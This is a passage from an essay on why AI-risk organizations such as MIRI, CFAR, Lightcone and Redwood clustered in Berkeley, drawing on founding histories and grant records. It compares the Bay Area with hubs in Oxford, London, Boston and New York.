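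Some people described harm. In January 2021 a LessWrong writer called sapphire argued that the norms of group houses seemed toxic to many people. The most extreme case was the Zizians, a violent breakaway group named after Ziz, a blogger who had been part of the Bay Area scene. LessWrong carried a link to a community alert about Ziz in February 2023, and in July 2025 readers discussed a *New York Times* article about the group that quoted Yudkowsky and others. The group was small and doesn't show what usually happened to people who moved. But the alert suggests that newcomers depended on the scene for warnings, because someone with few friends outside it would probably have had to hear them from other members.

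How much people depended on the community varied with what other work they could get. Adam Scholl, quoted by mingyuan, argued that the Bay Area gave people more "lines of retreat" than other places, because a programmer could find a well-paid new job without moving or making new friends. On this view, the technology industry made it safer to come for MIRI or CFAR. It was less safe for people without such skills and for foreigners whose visas depended on a particular employer. Vaniver thought that only two of the six people on LessWrong's core team were Americans and that the others were on visas.

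One of mingyuan's readers felt that living in Berkeley already required full commitment to the rationalist community. The reader disliked the city's politics so much that other rationalists seemed the only people to spend time with. Another reader had felt less confined to the community, having found good company among students, programmers and start-up founders. The first reader replied that they were too old for university life and did not code.

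## What founding histories and grant records say about later organizations

By 2020, someone who wanted to work on AI risk could change employers several times without leaving Berkeley, because other organizations had opened there after MIRI and CFAR. The founders of these later organizations are better sources on the anchoring claim than most of the people they hired, since someone starting a small nonprofit can usually choose its city. But founders write much more often about what their organization will do than about why they chose its location.

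The table ranks twelve organizations by how firmly the evidence ties their location to MIRI or CFAR. A dash in the fifth column means the rating relies on people's careers, dates and addresses, without a founder's explanation.

| Organization | Founded | Site | Personal link to MIRI or CFAR | Stated reason for the site | Evidence that MIRI or CFAR drew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived LessWrong, later Lightcone Infrastructure | 2017 | Berkeley | Founder met a MIRI employee socially | Founder had moved because MIRI and CFAR were there | Strong |
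| Lighthaven | Bought in 2022 | Downtown Berkeley | Lightcone runs it | Need for places to meet in person | Strong, through LessWrong |
| AI Impacts | 2014 | Berkeley | Began as a project at MIRI | — | Fairly strong |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2017 | Berkeley | Founder had helped to found CFAR and worked at MIRI | — | Moderate; the university is a rival cause |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Berkeley | One founder had worked at MIRI | — | Partial |
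| Constellation | By 2022 | Berkeley | Through Redwood | — | Partial |
| METR | 2022 | Berkeley | Indirect, through Paul Christiano | — | Weak |
| MATS | 2021 | Berkeley | Has used Lighthaven | — | Weak |
| FAR AI | 2022 | Berkeley | None clear | — | Weak |
| GiveWell | 2007 | San Francisco from 2013 | It had declined to recommend the institute | — | Very weak; donors are likelier |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | UC Berkeley | Founder advised MIRI | — | Very weak; he already taught there |
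| 80,000 Hours | 2011 | Bay Area from 2016 to 2019 | Shared social circle | — | Weak, and it left |

### How LessWrong came back

LessWrong was failing by 2016, and its revival is the best-documented case of a project that began in Berkeley because of MIRI and CFAR. Oliver Habryka, who led the revival, described it to Daniel Filan in *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka*. Yudkowsky had stopped moderating the site and was posting less. One angry user was creating hundreds of fake accounts a day to vote down people he disliked. The site ran on an old copy of Reddit's software, which had no tools to stop him, so people spent hours a day undoing his votes. Several earlier rescue attempts had failed.

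Habryka had just left the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he had worked during college, and was deciding what to do with his life. On a long walk with Vaniver on New Year's Eve, he said that perhaps he should revive LessWrong. He didn't know that Vaniver was the site's "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title for the person in charge. Vaniver told him this, and when Habryka asked whether he could revive the site, Vaniver said yes.

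Habryka told Filan that Vaniver had no plans for the site, while Vaniver believed that he had laid the groundwork in Texas. Both may be right, since Vaniver could have obtained authority over the site without deciding what to do with it. The software still needed to be rewritten, and Habryka took this on, although he admitted that he wasn't very good at coding.

In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, mingyuan wrote that Habryka and Vaniver had moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and CFAR were there, but put a question mark after Vaniver's name. Vaniver resolved that doubt in a reply about his job at MIRI. Habryka, however, told Filan that one of his top reasons for wanting to move to the United States was that a software engineer could make 150,000 to 250,000 a year there, compared with 50,000 to 70,000 in Germany. He had learned about the difference in pay on LessWrong, where readers were working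 out which careers would let them give the most to charity.

These reasons are compatible. Salaries explain why Habryka wanted to live in the United States, and MIRI and CFAR could explain why he preferred Berkeley to Seattle. His college may also have influenced where he lived. If MIRI and CFAR had been in Boston, he could have found a well-paid programming job there too, but he probably wouldn't have been on that walk with Vaniver.

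Location seems to have mattered less once the work had begun. Habryka thought earlier revivals had failed because nobody wants to write for a site they expect to decline, so he promised the main contributors that he would keep LessWrong healthy for five years. He could have made that promise by email. The LessWrong team also had practical help from CFAR. It still relied on CFAR for much of its administration in 2020, and mingyuan expected separating the two to be difficult.

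mingyuan didn't think this was the only story of its kind, but it was the only one mingyuan felt confident telling. Someone who had worked for four local organizations and helped to map the community's connections could vouch for just one founding partnership. Other pairs of founders must have met at parties, but a claim about a whole city needs more than one documented pair.

Habryka also gave Filan an example of influence that does not depend on where people live or work. A few years earlier, he had asked Christiano how to get people to work on a neglected approach to alignment. Christiano said that he often started by writing a blog post arguing for what he wanted to happen, and that surprisingly often the problem then got solved. Habryka believed that hundreds and probably thousands of people had changed their careers because of what they read on LessWrong.

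### From a website to a hotel

In September 2021 the LessWrong team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure. It also began running shared offices in Berkeley. Filan told his listeners at the start of the interview that he could use the offices for free.

Habryka explained the change of direction in *The Deep Lore of Lighthaven with Oliver Habryka (TBC episode)*. The team had learned during the pandemic how much their work depended on meeting in person. The pandemic had also led many people to leave the Bay Area, and the team saw an opportunity to persuade people to move to new places and to build somewhere for them to gather. Lightcone invested in Berkeley, although the pandemic could have been a good moment to start again in a cheaper city.

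On 4 November 2022 Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley, for $16.5 million. A company belonging to Jaan Tallinn lent it $20 million, which covered the price and $3.5 million of repairs and renovation. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy a week after the purchase. According to lawyers for its estate, CFAR and FTX's charitable foundation had discussed buying the hotel throughout that year as a retreat center for effective altruists. CFAR took part because Lightcone was still legally part of it.

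The renovation cost between $7 million and $8 million, about twice what the loan provided for it. Much of the rest came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants, many of which Tallinn funds. Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI risk, has an entry titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* that lists grants to Lightcone of $4.5 million in September 2022 and $3 million in October 2023, both apparently from Open Philanthropy.

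Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings with about 30,000 square feet of space, can be traced to MIRI and CFAR. People who had come for those two organizations revived LessWrong, and the LessWrong team, which already worked in the city, bought a hotel there that became the campus. But the purchase also required an unusual amount of money. Habryka later guessed that nobody would have been willing to pay for something so risky if FTX had never existed, even though he thought the project made sense in hindsight.

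Owning a building makes path dependence much stronger. The Singularity Institute rented halls for its Summits, so it could hold the conference in San Francisco one year and New York the next. Lightcone owns Lighthaven and cannot move it. Lightcone also cannot be sure a sale would recover what it spent, because it renovated the hotel unconventionally and Habryka found the resale value very hard to estimate. He valued the property at about $20 million but thought $15 million was also reasonable. At the lower price, a sale would leave Lightcone $5 million short of repaying the loan.

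### Former colleagues and shared offices

AI Impacts studies how and when advanced AI might arrive. Katja Grace started it in 2014 as a project at MIRI, so it took its Berkeley location directly from MIRI. This does not show that Grace would have picked Berkeley if she had started it independently. In 2020, Vaniver imagined how the community might gradually leave the Bay Area, with AI Impacts going first, then the LessWrong team and then MIRI, so he evidently did not think AI Impacts would have to wait for MIRI.

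Andrew Critch, who had helped found CFAR and had joined MIRI's research staff, started the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in 2017. He had first come to Berkeley for a doctorate. BERI helps academic researchers with hiring, purchases and other tasks that universities often do slowly, so being near a campus is useful.

Redwood Research, which began in 2021, has a narrower connection through one of its founders, Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI. Clusters often grow when employees leave and start organizations nearby, and MIRI may have helped keep him in Berkeley. But his job at MIRI does not show why he and his partners chose the site. Redwood also at first ran Constellation, an office shared by staff from several AI safety groups. A small group may take desks there to be near the other tenants, whether or not any of them ever worked for MIRI.

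METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, began in 2022 as Beth Barnes's team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Christiano had studied at UC Berkeley and attended MIRI's workshops, and both he and Barnes had worked for OpenAI in San Francisco. Given their other ties to the Bay Area, it would be arbitrary to credit MIRI with METR's location.

FAR AI's founding is also weak evidence that the early institutions drew later organizations to Berkeley. Its co-founder Adam Gleave had studied for a doctorate at UC Berkeley, which is enough to explain why he was in the city. MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, started in 2021 with help from a Stanford existential risk group and has since used Lighthaven as a venue. Such a program has an obvious reason to go where its mentors are, but by then the mentors worked for many employers.

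Later organizations may have chosen Berkeley for the people already there, without knowing why the first institutions settled in the area. A founder in 2022 who wanted to hire alignment researchers had good reason to consider Berkeley. Some of those researchers had come for MIRI or CFAR, and others for the university or the AI companies. Unless founders explained their choice, a shared location can't show which of these causes brought an organization there.

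### GiveWell's donors and Stuart Russell's university

GiveWell completed its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013, according to LessWrong's wiki, which doesn't give a reason. The Singularity Institute is unlikely to have been the reason. According to Timelines, Karnofsky published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" in May 2012, an essay explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He was willing to argue with its staff and visit its conference, but that would have been a weak reason to move GiveWell.

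GiveWell more likely moved to the Bay Area because of its funders. In 2012 it began working closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who lived in the area. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership. The timing is circumstantial evidence, but it fits the "funders' effects" that a reader suggested to ES and Vaidehi. GiveWell also chose San Francisco over Berkeley, where MIRI and CFAR were, which suggests that it wasn't trying to be near them.

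GiveWell's move put the staff of MIRI and CFAR's future main funder a short train ride from both organizations, though the reasons for the move seem to have had little to do with either. Two sets of organizations can therefore end up close together and become dependent on each other even if neither moved because of the other.

The location of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley is easier to explain, because Stuart Russell founded it in 2016 at the university where he had taught for three decades. MIRI may have influenced his interest in AI risk, since the 2009 edition of his textbook cites Yudkowsky. But MIRI was still in Santa Clara then, and Russell could have read Yudkowsky's work anywhere.

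The center made Berkeley more attractive to later arrivals. A doctoral student who came to work with Russell could attend MIRI's events and later take a job with one of the local nonprofits. In a survey, that student might be indistinguishable from someone who had come for MIRI.

### The stay of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, the careers charity, moved to the Bay Area and later left. LessWrong's wiki says the charity announced the move in May 2016 and completed it that October, but notes that its review of 2017 also mentions moving that year. The dates probably differ because the move was gradual, with a summer visit first and some staff arriving later. The charity moved to Britain in 2019 and was based in London by 2020.

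80,000 Hours seemed likely to stay in the Bay Area, but it left after about three years. It advised people on how to do good with their careers, and many of the employers it recommended were in the region. It had also become part of the local social life. Habryka decided to revive LessWrong at a New Year's party, which Vaniver tentatively recalled as an 80,000 Hours house party. If Vaniver was right, 80,000 Hours helped to start an organization that is still in the region.

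Its departure shows that nearby friends and potential partners were not enough to keep an organization that could do its work elsewhere. The wiki gives no reason for the decision, though visas, staff preferences or the organization's British origins might explain it. In 2020, Vaniver said the charity seemed to be doing well and noted that it had moved to another hub. This somewhat reassured him because it suggested that organizations could leave the Bay Area one at a time without destroying the community.

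A later survey supports his impression. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed roughly 350 people on what had helped them get into their work. It considered many of them to be doing especially promising work on global risks. When they chose their most important influences from a long list, about 125 chose 80,000 Hours, more than any other option. About 45 chose Yudkowsky's writing, and about 40 chose the rest of LessWrong. About 15 chose Lightcone's other work, which included its Berkeley offices.

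The survey covered influences since about 2020, when 80,000 Hours was already in Britain, so the charity could reach people from there. The survey does not show where those people went afterwards. Someone in Manchester might have read the charity's advice and then moved to Berkeley for a job, in which case the charity would have helped Berkeley recruit. The 15 mentions also understate the role of shared offices, because a person who already works in the field may value a desk among colleagues without considering it a reason they entered the field.

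### Who kept MIRI and CFAR going

Peter Thiel stopped supporting MIRI in 2015. Open Philanthropy began supporting it with $500,000 in 2016, followed by $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. The 2020 grant roughly equaled MIRI's total spending that year, when its staff was at its largest.

These three grants total $11.95 million. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) — Total Funding Raised* puts Open Philanthropy's support between 2016 and 2020 at about $14.8 million, which leaves almost $3 million for other grants, including one for a program to retrain people for AI safety work. The entry also lists a cryptocurrency donation of about $15 million in 2021, and estimates that MIRI had raised $55 million by 2025. On these figures, Open Philanthropy's support and the 2021 donation made up more than half of that total.

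The site's own check marked the $55 million as unverifiable, and it is probably too low. MIRI (2025) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025 and finish the year with $10 million in reserve. These amounts add up to between $52 million and $61 million, not counting anything MIRI spent before 2019. The two largest sources therefore probably provided closer to half of the total, or a little less. They still gave enough that MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025.

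Some of MIRI's smaller supporters had no obvious reason to care about Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute, based in the Boston area, gave MIRI about $250,000 in 2015. In 2017, MIRI was one of ten groups in a $1 million matching campaign run by Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley and Dan Smith (*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, 2017). A charity that raises money from poker players supported the campaign.

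Open Philanthropy lists seven grants to CFAR, worth $4,314,000 altogether. They fall into two groups:

| Purpose | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| General support | $1,035,000; $1,000,000 (2018); $375,000 (2020) | $2,410,000 |
| Camps for students | SPARC: $304,000; $560,000 (2018); $700,000 (2022). European Summer Program on Rationality: $340,000 | $1,904,000 |

44 percent of the money was for student camps, one of them in Europe. The general grants shrank and then stopped, while SPARC received its largest grant in 2022. A 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy may help explain this. Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people what had influenced them, then combined their answers with each program's costs to estimate the cost per unit of impact. Of the five programs in the published comparison, SPARC had the lowest cost per unit, at $9, and CFAR had the highest, at $273. The figure for the revived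 LessWrong was $46.

The comparison favored SPARC because volunteers did much of its work and the survey did not count the value of their time. CFAR also needed less money after it began its sabbatical in June 2020. Even so, the pattern suggests that Open Philanthropy was funding programs it expected to influence people and had no special commitment to keeping CFAR going in Berkeley.

Tallinn's support has been more personal and harder to measure. He was giving to the institute before it moved to Berkeley, and his company now holds the mortgage on Lighthaven, at 5 percent interest, or $1 million a year. When Lightcone could not pay on time in 2024, the company let it defer the payment until 2025. Tallinn and a company that works mainly for him also provided $1.7 million toward Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate. In return, he expects to pay only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone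 until the amount withheld totals $1.29 million.

Lightcone's central place in the community also has a financial cost. SFF asks people who know the field to recommend grants, but excludes them from decisions about their friends. Historically, about half of SFF's recommenders have had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone. An organization with fewer friends among the recommenders could have had more people recommending it.

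MIRI moved to California in 2005 partly to be near its donors. That reason has since weakened. Thiel and Moskovitz lived in the Bay Area, but an Estonian financed the largest building, and MIRI's largest gift of 2021 was in cryptocurrency. None of these donors seems to have required MIRI to stay in Berkeley. Their money let it afford an expensive city, but the same amount could have paid for more staff in Pittsburgh.

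### MIRI in 2026

MIRI still describes itself as based in Berkeley. Recent donations have put it in a strong financial position. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million toward a $6 million goal. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and SFF matched the first $1.6 million. An anonymous donor offered another $2.9 million in January, and Moskovitz gave $10 million soon after.

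Moskovitz supplied about 61 percent of this money, and the 350 smaller donors together supplied 11 percent. One of the smaller donors was Edwin Evans, apparently the same man who had supported the institute in its Atlanta years.

MIRI wrote that its reserves had roughly tripled. If they stood at $10 million beforehand, as MIRI had expected, the new money would have brought them to about $26 million. That is enough for more than three years at its 2026 budget of $8 million, so a lack of money is unlikely to force MIRI out of Berkeley soon.

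The work that brought mathematicians to Addison Street is now a small part of what MIRI does. MIRI says it focused mainly on technical research until about 2022, and since then on warning the public about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It now has a communications team of about seven and a policy team, which has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction bestseller list.

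Berkeley has fewer advantages for MIRI's policy work. The policy team concentrates on the US government in Washington, and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in November 2025. UC Berkeley's first-place ranking in mathematical logic is of little help with either. MIRI's continued presence in Berkeley is easier to explain by its staff, its habits and nearby organizations than by the needs of its current work.

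Lightcone, one of those neighbors, built the book's website and worked on its marketing materials. Habryka said that, if forced to give a number, he would give Lightcone about 7 percent of the credit for the book's impact. But the two organizations did not need to be in the same city for this work, and clients can evidently find Lightcone without belonging to Berkeley's rationalist community. In October 2025 Lightcone built a website in a week for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. The report's team said it had hired Lightcone only because Lightcone seemed best placed to work so fast, and that it did not endorse Lightcone's other activities.

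### Lighthaven's guests

Lighthaven is now the strongest evidence that the early institutions' location affects where events take place. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* counts more than 35 programs and large events there in the previous year, with many thousands of attendees. Outside organizations put on almost all of them. Longterm Wiki names five of the main ones:

- MATS, the training program for AI safety researchers.
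- Manifest, a gathering for people interested in forecasting and prediction markets.
- LessOnline, Lightcone's own conference for bloggers.
- The Progress Conference, about the causes of scientific and economic progress.
- EAGxBerkeley, a regional conference for effective altruists.

More than 600 people came to LessOnline in 2025. Even if all of the roughly 400 rationalists mingyuan had counted in the Bay Area attended, about 200 other people did too. Most of those others presumably went home afterwards, as visitors to the Singularity Summits had. The organizers of these events could also have used other halls in the Bay Area. Lighthaven can therefore explain why people met in Berkeley more easily than why they came to the region.

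In November 2025, 41 writers paid to attend Inkhaven, a month-long program at Lighthaven in which they published a blog post every day. They wrote about 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong that month, or 28 percent. The writers covered most of the program's costs themselves. Fellows at the Santa Clara house had also lived together and written for LessWrong, but the institute had paid for their food and beds.

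Lighthaven nearly pays for itself. In 2025 it took in about $3.2 million and spent $3.6 million, including that year's mortgage interest, so donors had to cover the remaining $400,000. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects needed a further $1.7 million. When Habryka asked for donations at the end of the year, he expected Lightcone to shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lighthaven's projected revenue for 2026 was $3.5 million, although in June its autumn bookings were still sparse.

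In November 2026 Lightcone was still running LessWrong and Lighthaven, and had decided the first round of grants on Lightcone Commons, an online service that helps donors find projects and share the cost of funding them. The service builds on software that SFF and another program have used to distribute more than $100 million. Of each grant, 3 percent goes to Lightcone and 2 percent to the people who evaluate the applications. The 3 percent fee could give Lightcone income that does not depend on a building in Berkeley.

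CFAR still teaches in the Bay Area, although its staff now work mostly remotely. On 3 December 2026, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene (2026) used *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* to invite applications from people who could attend a workshop there in person from 23 to 27 March 2027. They hope it will feel like "a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists".

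## Comparison with Oxford, London, New York and Boston

We can't observe how AI safety would have developed with MIRI in a different city, but we can compare the Bay Area with other cities where the work started early. If the work gathers wherever an early institution happens to settle, Oxford should have its own cluster. If it follows the big AI companies, Oxford should have very little and London should have a lot. The comparison is rough because these cities shared donors and speakers with the Bay Area, and some lost people to it.

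### Oxford's philosophers

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, the year the Singularity Institute moved to Silicon Valley. He had joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board the previous October. He already worked at Oxford, which is enough to explain why he founded FHI there, just as Stuart Russell already taught at Berkeley when he founded his center there. By 2013 Joshua Fox thought that FHI's work rivaled MIRI's and in some ways surpassed it, as he wrote in *The Singularity Wars*.

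Scott Alexander's *Tumblr on MIRI* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) lists FHI's opening among the signs that MIRI's concerns had spread. That probably gives MIRI too much credit, since Bostrom came from the same Extropian circle as Yudkowsky and did not need MIRI to interest him in the subject. The post also lists Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which is better evidence because it drew at least partly on MIRI's research. MIRI thus influenced work in Oxford without anyone moving.

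Other organizations formed around the same people. Toby Ord, who worked at FHI, and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009, asking members to pledge a tenth of their income to charity. 80,000 Hours followed in 2011. These groups began in Oxford because the philosophers who worked out the ideas of effective altruism happened to live there, not because anyone had picked the city as a base for a worldwide movement.

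In the movement's 2020 survey, 100 of 1,163 respondents lived in the Bay Area, about 80 in London and about 50 in Oxford. Oxford has around 160,000 people and the Bay Area more than seven million, so effective altruists were over twenty times as common in Oxford. Comparing Oxford with the city of Berkeley alone would be fairer and would show a much smaller gap. Still, Oxford had no large AI company, and a few philosophers with university jobs were evidently enough to start a hub there. This supports the anchoring claim in general, but it does not show that MIRI did the same for Berkeley.

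FHI's later history is a test of whether a hub can outlast the institution that started it. In 2020 the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from raising money and hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024. By then some of its work had moved elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI, became independent in 2021. Ord moved to another research program at the same university.

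These two cases suggest that some of the work continued after the closure, but there is no good count of how many people left Oxford. Unlike FHI, MIRI is an independent nonprofit, so no university faculty could freeze its hiring. This may be part of the reason Berkeley still has its oldest AI risk institution.

### Thiel's money and DeepMind's London office

London's case begins in San Francisco because Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and there was nobody in London to fund it. He had tried to raise money in London for a games company in the 1990s. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that during one attempt a self-described venture capitalist took Hassabis to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader.

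In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit on how neuroscience could guide the design of AGI. One of his slides showed the name DeepMind, which had not appeared in public before. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the lecture was a pretext for a minute with Peter Thiel. Hassabis refused Hodson an interview, and most of Hodson's sources were anonymous. But Business Insider reported that Hassabis later told the *New York Times* he had prepared for the meeting for a year.

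Knowing that Thiel loved chess, Hassabis talked to him about the bishop and the knight, which players value equally despite their different strengths. Thiel asked him back the next day to hear about the company. Mallaby placed the first conversation at the conference, while Business Insider placed it at a party in Thiel's house. The accounts may describe the same occasion, since Thiel had also given a party for the 2007 Summit. According to *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's biography, Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced both founders to Thiel.

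By Hodson's account, Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Business Insider put his investment at about $2.25 million, which is roughly the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. Mallaby said that Hassabis had no plan B, because nobody else was "crazy enough" to invest in a company whose first product was more than a decade away. If Mallaby is right, the Singularity Institute's conference played a large part in getting DeepMind started.

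The investment is also relevant to LessWrong's old argument about whether Thiel would have supported the Singularity Institute if it had stayed in Atlanta. He invested in a company more than 5,000 miles from his home. Hassabis had to travel to ask for the money, but he might have been able to ask outside the Bay Area, since Thiel had spoken at the previous year's Summit in New York.

DeepMind stayed in London throughout. Its first office was an attic on Russell Square, across the road from University College London, where Hassabis and Legg had met. Many of its early recruits came from Europe. Hassabis said in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) that his main reason for staying was the talent in Britain that American companies were overlooking. He had expected DeepMind to face no competition for four or five years. He also wanted a global perspective on AI and thought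 that its makers should not all come from "20 square miles of the U.S."

Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, gave a similar explanation in Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder*. He said that being somewhat removed from Silicon Valley's way of doing things had helped, and that the very best people were often willing to work anywhere.

Both men gave their reasons after succeeding, and both had lived in London before they started. If they had lived elsewhere, they might have found equally good reasons to stay there. But Hassabis stayed in London after Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, when moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View would have been easy. Mallaby estimated that Google then spent nearly a billion dollars a year on research in London.

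DeepMind is therefore a strong counterexample to the idea that serious AI work had to be in the Bay Area, though it needed Californian money both times. It also shows that concern about dangerous AI could shape institutions elsewhere. According to one of Hodson's sources, DeepMind and Google signed an agreement before the sale that would put any AGI DeepMind built under an ethics board's control.

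### Boston and a conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, began in the Boston area in March 2014. *Future of Life Institute*, an old copy of a Wikipedia article, lists five founders. Three were at local universities. Max Tegmark was a physicist at MIT, Viktoriya Krakovna was a graduate student at Harvard, and Meia Chita-Tegmark was a graduate student at Boston University. The other two were Jaan Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which is much closer to MIRI's office than to FLI's.

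MIRI gives the Singularity Summit part of the credit for FLI because of Tegmark's contact with the Summit. This is plausible, since Tegmark spoke at the 2011 Summit and Tallinn was already one of the Singularity Institute's main donors. But MIRI is judging its own influence, and its current short history mentions the Summit but not FLI. If the 2011 Summit did matter, the contact took place in New York, so the institute's conference could spread its ideas without being held in the Bay Area.

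FLI drew heavily on the universities around it. The speakers at its launch at MIT in May 2014 included Andrew McAfee and Frank Wilczek of MIT, the Harvard geneticist Ting Wu, and Tallinn, who had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in England (Future of Life Institute, 2014). CSER reported the launch in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). Boston's professors gave FLI the kind of local help that Stanford had given the first Summit.

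FLI, based in Boston, soon had more influence than its age would suggest. In January 2015 it brought leading AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet the organizations studying the long-term risks. The participants went home afterward, but MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) calls the conference the turning point in how its concerns were received.

Boston did not become a hub like Berkeley, although it had an early institution, famous universities and many technology jobs. FLI recruited volunteers locally, but its staff of more than 35 now works across the United States and Europe. Krakovna went to London to work for DeepMind. One early organization is evidently not enough to create a hub, particularly if it mainly does work that does not require a shared office, such as campaigns, grants and conferences.

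Boston's late start may also have mattered. Path dependence means that a city that starts later has to offer more than the first one did, and a Harvard student who wanted a job in AI safety in 2014 could already go to Berkeley or Oxford.

### New York's meetup

New York's community started early. Local readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong, formed OBNYC, one of the earliest meetup groups. The Singularity Institute held two of its Summits in the city. GiveWell was there until 2013, and Luke Muehlhauser had named New York as one of the two best places for hiring.

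It also attracted Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president. According to Timelines, he had co-founded a company called Personalized Medicine by September 2011, and he left the institute for it. The company launched as MetaMed in February 2013 and searched the medical literature for individual patients. Several people from the rationalist community worked on it. MetaMed closed within a few years, and even if it had prospered, it would have employed rationalists to study illnesses rather than AI.

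New York had the readers, some wealthy supporters and a lively community, but no organization that would pay someone to work on AI risk. The Bay Area had one from 2005. This comparison is the most favorable to the anchoring claim, because the claim is that such an organization was important, and New York lacked one.

New York also had corporate AI research, so the presence of AI companies distinguishes it less clearly from the Bay Area than it may seem. Facebook set up an AI laboratory at the end of 2013 under Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, with one of its offices in the city. LeCun has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity, so researchers worried about that risk were unlikely to gather around him. An AI company may attract safety researchers only if some of its leaders take their concerns seriously.

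Participants attributed New York's weakness mostly to Berkeley. Some rationalists accused the Berkeley community of openly trying to absorb other communities, a harsher view of the brain drain that mingyuan described.

If they were right, New York is not an independent example of what happens without an institution. Some people who might have founded one there may have moved to California, and fewer of them would have had a reason to go if MIRI had been in Oxford. The comparison would then show how strongly Berkeley attracted people, but it would understate what New York could have done by itself.

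### Would the community have existed without Berkeley?

In September 2020, mingyuan opened a discussion of where the rationalist community should live with *The rationalist community's location problem*. People had always told the Berkeley rationalists to move somewhere better, mingyuan wrote, but never agreed on where. The suggestions included New York, London, Oxford, a castle and "wherever the speaker is from".

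Oliver Habryka suspected that the rationalist community as a whole would basically not exist without the Berkeley hub. mingyuan, who reported this view in *Location Discussion Takeaways*, was not sure it was right. Without one large hub, local meetups might have become more important, as they were in OBNYC's early days.

In his reply, Vaniver guessed that several American cities would have had communities even if MIRI had been in Oxford. He added that those communities might have been healthier because they kept their members, and that people might have changed cities when they changed jobs. He expected that people would have been less likely to see one city as the main hub, but he was not convinced that this would have made a large difference to the community's work.

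He was less sure about recruitment. He felt that most of the good people were already in the United States or could get there, but he knew that he was judging mainly from people who had. The members of LessWrong's team who were on visas could be evidence for either side. Perhaps they showed that immigration was a manageable obstacle. Or perhaps a MIRI in Oxford would have collected even more people like them, because so many Europeans could have come more easily. (Britain's departure from the European Union in 2020 would have made that advantage smaller.)

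Habryka was talking about a world with no Berkeley hub, while Vaniver imagined MIRI in another city, where a different hub could have grown. Both could be right, since the community may have needed a place where its most committed members could meet every day, but that place may not have needed to be Berkeley.

Their disagreement also conflates the community's past and present needs. A community may not need a hub to begin, but may come to need one after its members have taken jobs and bought houses there. mingyuan took Habryka's suspicion as a reason to be careful about leaving in 2020. That was sensible, but the danger of breaking up an established community is poor evidence about what would have happened if it had formed elsewhere.

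Oxford gives Vaniver's side some support, because a hub developed there without MIRI. New York can support either side, because it shows that a community can start without an institution but may never produce any full-time work on AI risk. Neither man had evidence that would settle the matter, and Vaniver said parts of it were hard to evaluate.

### AI companies as a rival explanation

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic there in 2021. Both companies hired people to work on AI safety, so later organizations may have come to the Bay Area because of these companies rather than MIRI. Dates can rule this out in some cases, so the table sorts the twelve organizations compared earlier by when they started or, for GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, when they arrived.

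| Period | Organizations | Companies that could have drawn them |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2014 | GiveWell, AI Impacts | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic |
| 2016 to 2017 | 80,000 Hours, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, revived LessWrong | OpenAI |
| 2021 to 2022 | Redwood Research, MATS, METR, FAR AI, Constellation, Lighthaven | OpenAI and Anthropic |

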